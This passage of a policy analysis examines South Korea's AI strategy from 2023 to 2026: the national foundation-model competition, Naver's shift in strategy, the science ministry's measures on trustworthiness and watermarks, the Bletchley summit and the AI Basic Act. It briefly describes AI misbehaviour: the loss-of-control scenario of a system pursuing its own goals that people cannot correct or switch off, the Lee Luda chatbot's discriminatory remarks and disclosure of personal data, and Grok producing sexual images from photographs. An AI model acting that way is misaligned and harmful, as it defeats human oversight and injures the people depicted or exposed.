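The clearest case of exclusion happened outside Lee's ministry. Koh Jean's presidential committee was designing a hub for Digital Platform Government that would connect about 17,000 public systems, including tax and company registration. An early design listed OpenAI and Google among the private participants. By June 2023 they were no longer included because of concerns about using foreign models in a government project, and the suppliers of hyperscale AI were Naver, SK Telecom, LG Electronics and Kakao Brain, according to Daum's *Korea to introduce hyper-scale AI for government administrative services* (2023). The concern is understandable for a system that handles tax records, but a rule about where the data may go would have addressed it more narrowly.

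Lee's ministry subsidised Korean models and Korean chips but kept the market open to foreign firms. A Korean bank or hospital could still buy GPT-4 at its own expense.

Many Koreans did choose American models. ChatGPT's mobile app had about 18.76 million monthly users in Korea in October 2026, 43.8% more than a year earlier, as Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports in *Naver, Kakao pivot to platform-based AI agents amid global competition*. Kakao, whose subsidiary was on the committee's list of suppliers, now offers ChatGPT to its customers, and about 13 million people had signed up by the end of June.

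### The competition for a national model

In its April 2025 follow-up plan, the government set aside 157.6 billion won to ease the shortage of computing power by renting 2,000 advanced GPUs for a project called WBL. This was apparently the forerunner of the national competition, which the ministry launched in June 2025. The goal was a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

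This support was more concentrated than Lee's, which had helped many firms a little. The ministry selected five teams, gave each about 1,000 GPUs and planned to eliminate all but two. Judges awarded up to 40 points for benchmark tests, 35 for experts' assessments and 25 for users' opinions.

Naver Cloud and NC AI's team were eliminated in the first round, in January 2026. Most observers had expected only one team to be eliminated. Naver's problem was its encoders, the components that turn images and sound into numbers a language model can process. The ministry allowed teams to use open-source designs, but they had to erase the learned parameters and retrain the component on their own data. Naver had kept the parameters unchanged. It replied that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed part was minor, but the evaluation had already begun and the ministry did not consider the explanation,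 according to Asia Economy's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026).

Whether the decision was right depends on what "independent" should mean. Nobody can take back an encoder that Naver has already downloaded under an open licence, so the immediate risk to Korean control was small. But a company that borrows a component may have to wait for somebody else to improve it, and the ministry was paying for the ability to build a whole model from scratch. The ministry had a fair case under its own rules, but they were not very clear, and after the round Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung promised more detailed guidelines on what counts as "from scratch".

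The ministry then offered a second chance to fill the empty place. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao all said they were not considering it, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). Motif Technologies took the place but was eliminated in August, although it led the four teams on the international index. Money Today attributes the elimination mainly to the user assessment by 49 professionals and fewer than 200 members of the public. The gap between first and fourth place was 5 points in that assessment, compared with 4 on the benchmarks and 2.4 in the experts' scores.

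Even Motif was far from the 95% target. It scored 47 points, about three-quarters of the 63 points that a version of Anthropic's Claude, the leading model, scored on the same index. Ryu concluded that handing out GPUs a thousand at a time would not close the gap, according to *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026).

The ministry therefore plans a separate programme from March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won of public money, twelve times its hyperscale AI budget for 2023. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won is for training data, and companies must match the state's investment, as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American firms, and the programme aims for a model close to the best Chinese ones.

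Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that the ministry had first considered giving this work to the competition's two winners. It switched to an open call because giving the same companies ten times as many GPUs would have looked like favouritism, according to 서 (2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). The competition will still choose its two finalists in February 2027, but their prize is now uncertain.

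In Lee Gyu-lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026), Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out that the competition's original purpose had also been to build a frontier model. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon wrote more bluntly that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the competition began: "What was lacking was our strategy." His criticism fits 2023 at least as well, because Baek had told Lee in person that capital and speed would decide the race, and the ministry took more than three years to plan spending on that scale.

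### Naver after the competition

In April 2026 Naver, the best-known Korean developer in 2023, closed its chatbot, Clova X, and its AI search service, Cue:, both of which ran on HyperCLOVA X. It now builds AI into its existing search and shopping pages instead, where a conversational search feature called AI Tab attracted more than 4 million users in about two months. Naver says that advertisements in its AI search summaries lead to purchases more than three times as often as ordinary search advertisements. This approach draws on Naver's years of data on Korean searches, reviews and purchases, which OpenAI can't easily copy.

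Naver also still has the state's support. In September 2026 a group of 32 companies and institutions led by Naver Cloud beat SK Telecom's group to a government contract for a cybersecurity model. Naver's group will be able to use up to 256 Nvidia GPUs for ten months, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026).

The government's own alternative to ChatGPT, "AI for all", will come from other companies. Teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao are due to launch its free services, all on Korean models, on 15 December 2026. Bae has promised that they will match the quality of global companies' services, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). In 2023 the ministry paid for 124 organisations to try Korean models, while "AI for all" will let the whole population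 compare them with ChatGPT.

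## How Lee and the ministry answered calls to address the risks

Lee explained his view of the risks most fully in *'Trustworthy, safe AI will provide opportunity for global common prosperity'*, an article published under his own name in The Korea Times. It appeared on 1 November 2023, as ministers gathered in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Lee opened with Skynet, the AI system that tries to wipe out humanity in the film *The Terminator*, and with the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He then asked whether AI was a threat or an opportunity, and did not mention extinction again. He went on to discuss convincing false answers, deepfakes of celebrities, and malicious uses that could endanger social order and democracy.

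### Safety as a selling point

Lee argued that AI products without safety assurances could not compete in Korea or abroad. In his view, a policy that helped companies provide those assurances would help them export, and they should not see it as "burdensome regulations".

This is partly right, but "cannot compete" is too strong. A hospital buying software cares whether it works, and unreliable output was one reason Korean companies were struggling to make money from their models. Buyers also find it hard to check a model themselves, so a trusted certificate could help a careful supplier win business. However, ChatGPT was notorious for making things up and still attracted the huge audience that Lee had pointed to in the spring.

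The argument also applies poorly to people harmed by a product they never bought. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual video is not a customer of the company whose software made it. When an employer uses AI to screen job applicants, the employer chooses the software, and a rejected applicant cannot switch to a different one.

Korea had already had a case of this kind with Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, which the start-up ScatterLab launched in December 2020. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024) describes how it attracted hundreds of thousands of users within a month, then caused a scandal by making discriminatory remarks and disclosing personal data. ScatterLab had trained it on conversations from its other services without proper consent. The outcry led the company to withdraw the chatbot, much as Lee Jong-ho's argument would predict. But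 the Personal Information Protection Commission also fined ScatterLab for misusing people's messages, which it could do because the privacy law was binding.

### Trustworthiness, misuse and loss of control

The dangers in Lee's article need different remedies. A medical model that invents a dose is unreliable, and better training and testing can help. Making a model more reliable would not prevent a flawless fake video of a politician, because the model is doing what its user wants. Preventing such misuse takes limits on what the model will produce, labels on its output, or penalties for the user. Skynet is an example of loss of control, in which a capable system pursues its own goals and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Guarding against that would mean testing models for dangerous abilities and being ready to halt their development.

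Most of the ministry's measures in 2023 dealt with trustworthiness. Watermarks were its main measure against misuse, and the ministry had no measures aimed specifically at loss of control.

The best-known call to act on loss of control was an open letter in March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Lee is not known to have responded. The Asia Business Daily quoted his remarks at a 14 April briefing about competition and meeting Sam Altman, but none about a pause. A pause would have affected Korean companies very little, because their models were generally weaker than GPT-4. They could have kept working while OpenAI waited, so Lee had a commercial reason to support a pause. Perhaps he thought it would never happen, or perhaps nobody asked him about it.

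### The ministry's measures

The hyperscale AI plan of April 2023 was mostly about industry, but it included research on false answers, logical reasoning and filtering bias. The ministry also planned a data set for checking whether a model produced unethical, harmful or factually distorted output. According to The Asia Business Daily, the ministry counted a 265.5-billion-won programme of basic research on deep learning towards this work. The programme began in 2022 and covered models' ability to learn as well as their reliability.

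On 16 August the ministry launched a legal group on AI with 41 members in four subcommittees. The group was supposed to produce a roadmap, but it is unclear whether it did.

That month the ministry was also discussing watermarks with companies, after American firms had agreed with the White House to use them. A ministry official argued in Daum News' *Korea considers watermarking AI-generated content to mitigate side effects* (2023) that nobody could stop people from using AI, so guidelines for identifying its products might help the industry more than they hurt it. This is close to Lee's own reasoning. The article also notes that people can leave off visible labels, so researchers were working on marks that only a machine can detect. Even those do not help if a forger uses a model whose developer never added them.

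The Digital Bill of Rights followed on 25 September. The charter has five principles (freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity) and 23 more detailed ones. Yoon had presented the five in a speech at New York University a year earlier, and the ministry had worked them out with a panel of experts. According to *South Korea*, by Park, Chae and Mok, the charter includes protection from discrimination by digital technology, control over one's personal information, and a right to demand non-digital alternatives from public services. In December, Lee wrote in his foreword to the ministry's commentary on the charter that the government would use the charter as the standard for new rules on AI safety.

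People who believe an algorithm has discriminated against them cannot enforce the charter in court, because it is not a law. Since March 2024, an amendment to the privacy law, which was outside Lee's remit, has given people a legal right, with some exceptions, to reject fully automated decisions that significantly affect their rights or duties.

Lee presented the ministry's main plan on AI risks on 25 October, at a meeting with Naver, Kakao, LG and other companies. It had four main parts:

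- The ministry would write guidelines for particular fields, such as recruitment and services based on generative AI.
- Private bodies would check and certify AI products from November. Certification was voluntary, with a pilot in December for companies developing high-risk AI.
- A guidebook on high-risk AI would follow in the first quarter of 2024.
- The ministry would recommend watermarks and consider making labels mandatory in stages, after hearing from industry.

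The companies at the meeting agreed that watermarks were necessary and said they would introduce them gradually, as the technology allowed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Introduce 'Watermark' on AI Creations to Enhance AI Trust*.

The ministry also set aside 22 billion won for research into problems such as bias, opacity and malfunctions. The Asia Business Daily says the money covers three years until 2027, while Daum News' *Gov't to enhance AI trustworthiness with watermarking* (2023) gives the period as 2022 to 2027. Even over the shorter period, that is about 7 billion won a year, less than 2% of what the ministry was spending on its hyperscale AI plan in 2023. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the larger budget also paid for work on reliability.

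None of these measures placed a binding duty on companies, but they could still have had some effect because Korean companies tend to follow the government's lead. Park and colleagues found that companies' internal AI guidelines closely resembled official ones, and that the ministry used incentives and direct talks to steer firms even when it called the result self-regulation. This approach works best on large firms that deal with the ministry regularly and has much less influence on small or foreign developers.

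### "Permit first, regulate later"

Binding duties required a law, and in early 2023 a committee of the National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, discussed an AI bill that merged several lawmakers' proposals, with input from the ministry. Under the bill's principle of "permit first, regulate later", a company could launch an AI product without prior approval, and the state would step in only if problems emerged. Park and colleagues trace the wording to a 2018 provision in Korea's general law on regulation, which a 2022 AI bill had copied.

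Oh Byoung-il, president of the digital rights group Jinbonet, explained civil society's objections in an article for APC, an international network of such groups. He wrote that the bill mainly promoted industry, set no duties or penalties for providers, and offered no remedies to people harmed by AI. He also had reasons to distrust the ministry as a regulator. It and the justice ministry had given a private company facial recognition data on 170 million Koreans and foreigners, without their consent, to improve airport immigration checks.

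Oh probably overstated the bill's lack of duties. Park, Chae and Mok say that it required providers of high-risk AI to notify users and take measures to make the AI reliable, and industry attacked these requirements as too strict. Oh's points about penalties and remedies were stronger. A state that plans to regulate later will eventually need a way to punish companies or compensate victims.

The National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, issued a decision on the subject in July 2023. Park and colleagues cite it for the criticism that lawmakers wanted to prevent the risks of AI but tolerated them by regulating only afterwards or leaving out necessary sanctions. These gaps matter more for medical systems, where a fault can kill someone, than for film recommendations, which a company can correct the next day.

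The ministry wanted minimal regulation so that rules would not hinder the industry's growth. Park and colleagues also report that some critics of the European Union's approach argued that legislators who sort AI into risk categories without enough evidence may regulate harmless uses too heavily and dangerous ones too lightly. This risk is a good reason to be careful about approval requirements, but it does not justify leaving victims without compensation, since a court can award damages without predicting which products will fail.

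Lee is not known to have commented on the "permit first" principle. In October he promised support for private certification and an "appropriate regulatory system", but the promise was vague. He probably supported the principle, since his ministry had contributed to the bill and was arguing for minimal regulation abroad. Some stricter lawmakers also supported it in another 2023 bill, which combined it with criminal penalties for prohibited AI. The merged bill stalled and expired with that parliament in 2024.

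### Bletchley

At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November, Lee spoke in a session on what policymakers should do to reduce the risks. He said Korea and others had to secure adequate reliability and safety "within the scope that does not hinder the development of AI technology," according to The Korea Times' *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit*.

This condition is somewhat at odds with his newspaper article of the same day. If safety always made products more competitive, he would not need to say that it must not hinder development. The condition matters only when the two conflict, and then, taken literally, it puts development first. Lee may have meant only that rules should be proportionate, which few of the ministers present would have disputed. Their joint declaration also recommended an approach friendly to innovation.

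Lee also called for an international AI organisation under the United Nations, and Yoon supported the idea by video the next day. Press and ministry accounts of the summit do not specify what powers the organisation would have. Minimal regulation at home would fit easily with an organisation that only hosted discussions, but not with one that could inspect laboratories.

The ministry's own account, *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), mentions that Lee also promoted low-power AI chips as a way to cut energy use and carbon emissions. After the summit, he said Korea would carefully consider two ideas from it, a framework for testing AI safety and research institutes devoted to AI safety. These were the closest he came in 2023 to a measure that could deal with loss of control.

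In May 2024, when Korea co-hosted the follow-up AI Seoul Summit, Lee announced plans for an AI Safety Institute at a state electronics laboratory, according to Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). The institute opened in November, three months after he left office.

### The AI Basic Act

A new parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act turned several of the ministry's 2023 ideas into legal duties, as the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes. The Act uses "high-impact AI" for what the ministry had called high-risk AI.

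| Subject | The ministry's position in 2023 | Duty under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content | Recommended watermarks, with mandatory labels under consideration | Providers must tell users that they are using AI and label its output |
| High-risk AI | Guidebook and voluntary certification | Operators must manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records |
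| The most powerful models | Safety testing under consideration after Bletchley | Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks |

The last duty applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations that also meet other criteria. By a common rule of thumb, training the 82-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA of 2021 took about 7 × 10²² calculations, less than a thousandth of that threshold. The duty therefore applies to models far larger than the ones Lee was promoting.

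The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars, while the European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 35 million euros. Seungmin Helen Lee notes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) that the Korean maximum would mean little to most medium-sized and large companies. The ministry has also postponed most fines and investigations until at least January 2027, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the ministry's documents describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

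Companies nevertheless complain about the burden. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% did not feel ready to comply, and many businesses say the definition of high-impact AI is unclear. Amazon's cloud division has been more positive. 심 (2026) reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* that it praised Korea for putting guidance before punishment in the first year and called the Act a useful example for other countries. But Amazon sells AI services, so it would naturally prefer guidance to fines.

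Civil society groups still consider the law too favourable to industry. Chang Yeo-kyeong of the Institute for Digital Rights said in Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *AI Governance and Information Rights* (2026) that the ministry had excluded these groups from the drafting and not consulted the Human Rights Commission, even though the Act provides for assessments of AI's effects on basic rights. In September 2025 the commission urged parliament to be cautious about a proposal to suspend some duties on companies, according to MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025).

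The Act offers limited protection against deepfakes, one of Lee's main examples in 2023. In January 2026, Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. Seungmin Helen Lee points out that the Act would only require such an image to be labelled, with a small fine if the label was missing. A victim would have to rely on a separate sexual violence law, under which people who make such images to distribute them can be imprisoned.

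People affected by somebody else's AI may have no protection under the Act. At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said that a bank assessing loan applications with AI it developed itself could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duty to tell applicants about the system. Applicants who do not know that AI was involved can hardly challenge its assessment. According to ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026), Kang was warning about a possible reading of the law and did not say that such banks are exempt.

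At the same event, Jeong Jun-hwa of parliament's research service said that the Act did not adequately cover compensation or how developers and operators should share liability when an AI agent causes harm. But he wanted the government to assess the social and economic effects of any new rules before adding them. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that ten days before the event, the national AI strategy committee had decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except in defence and security.
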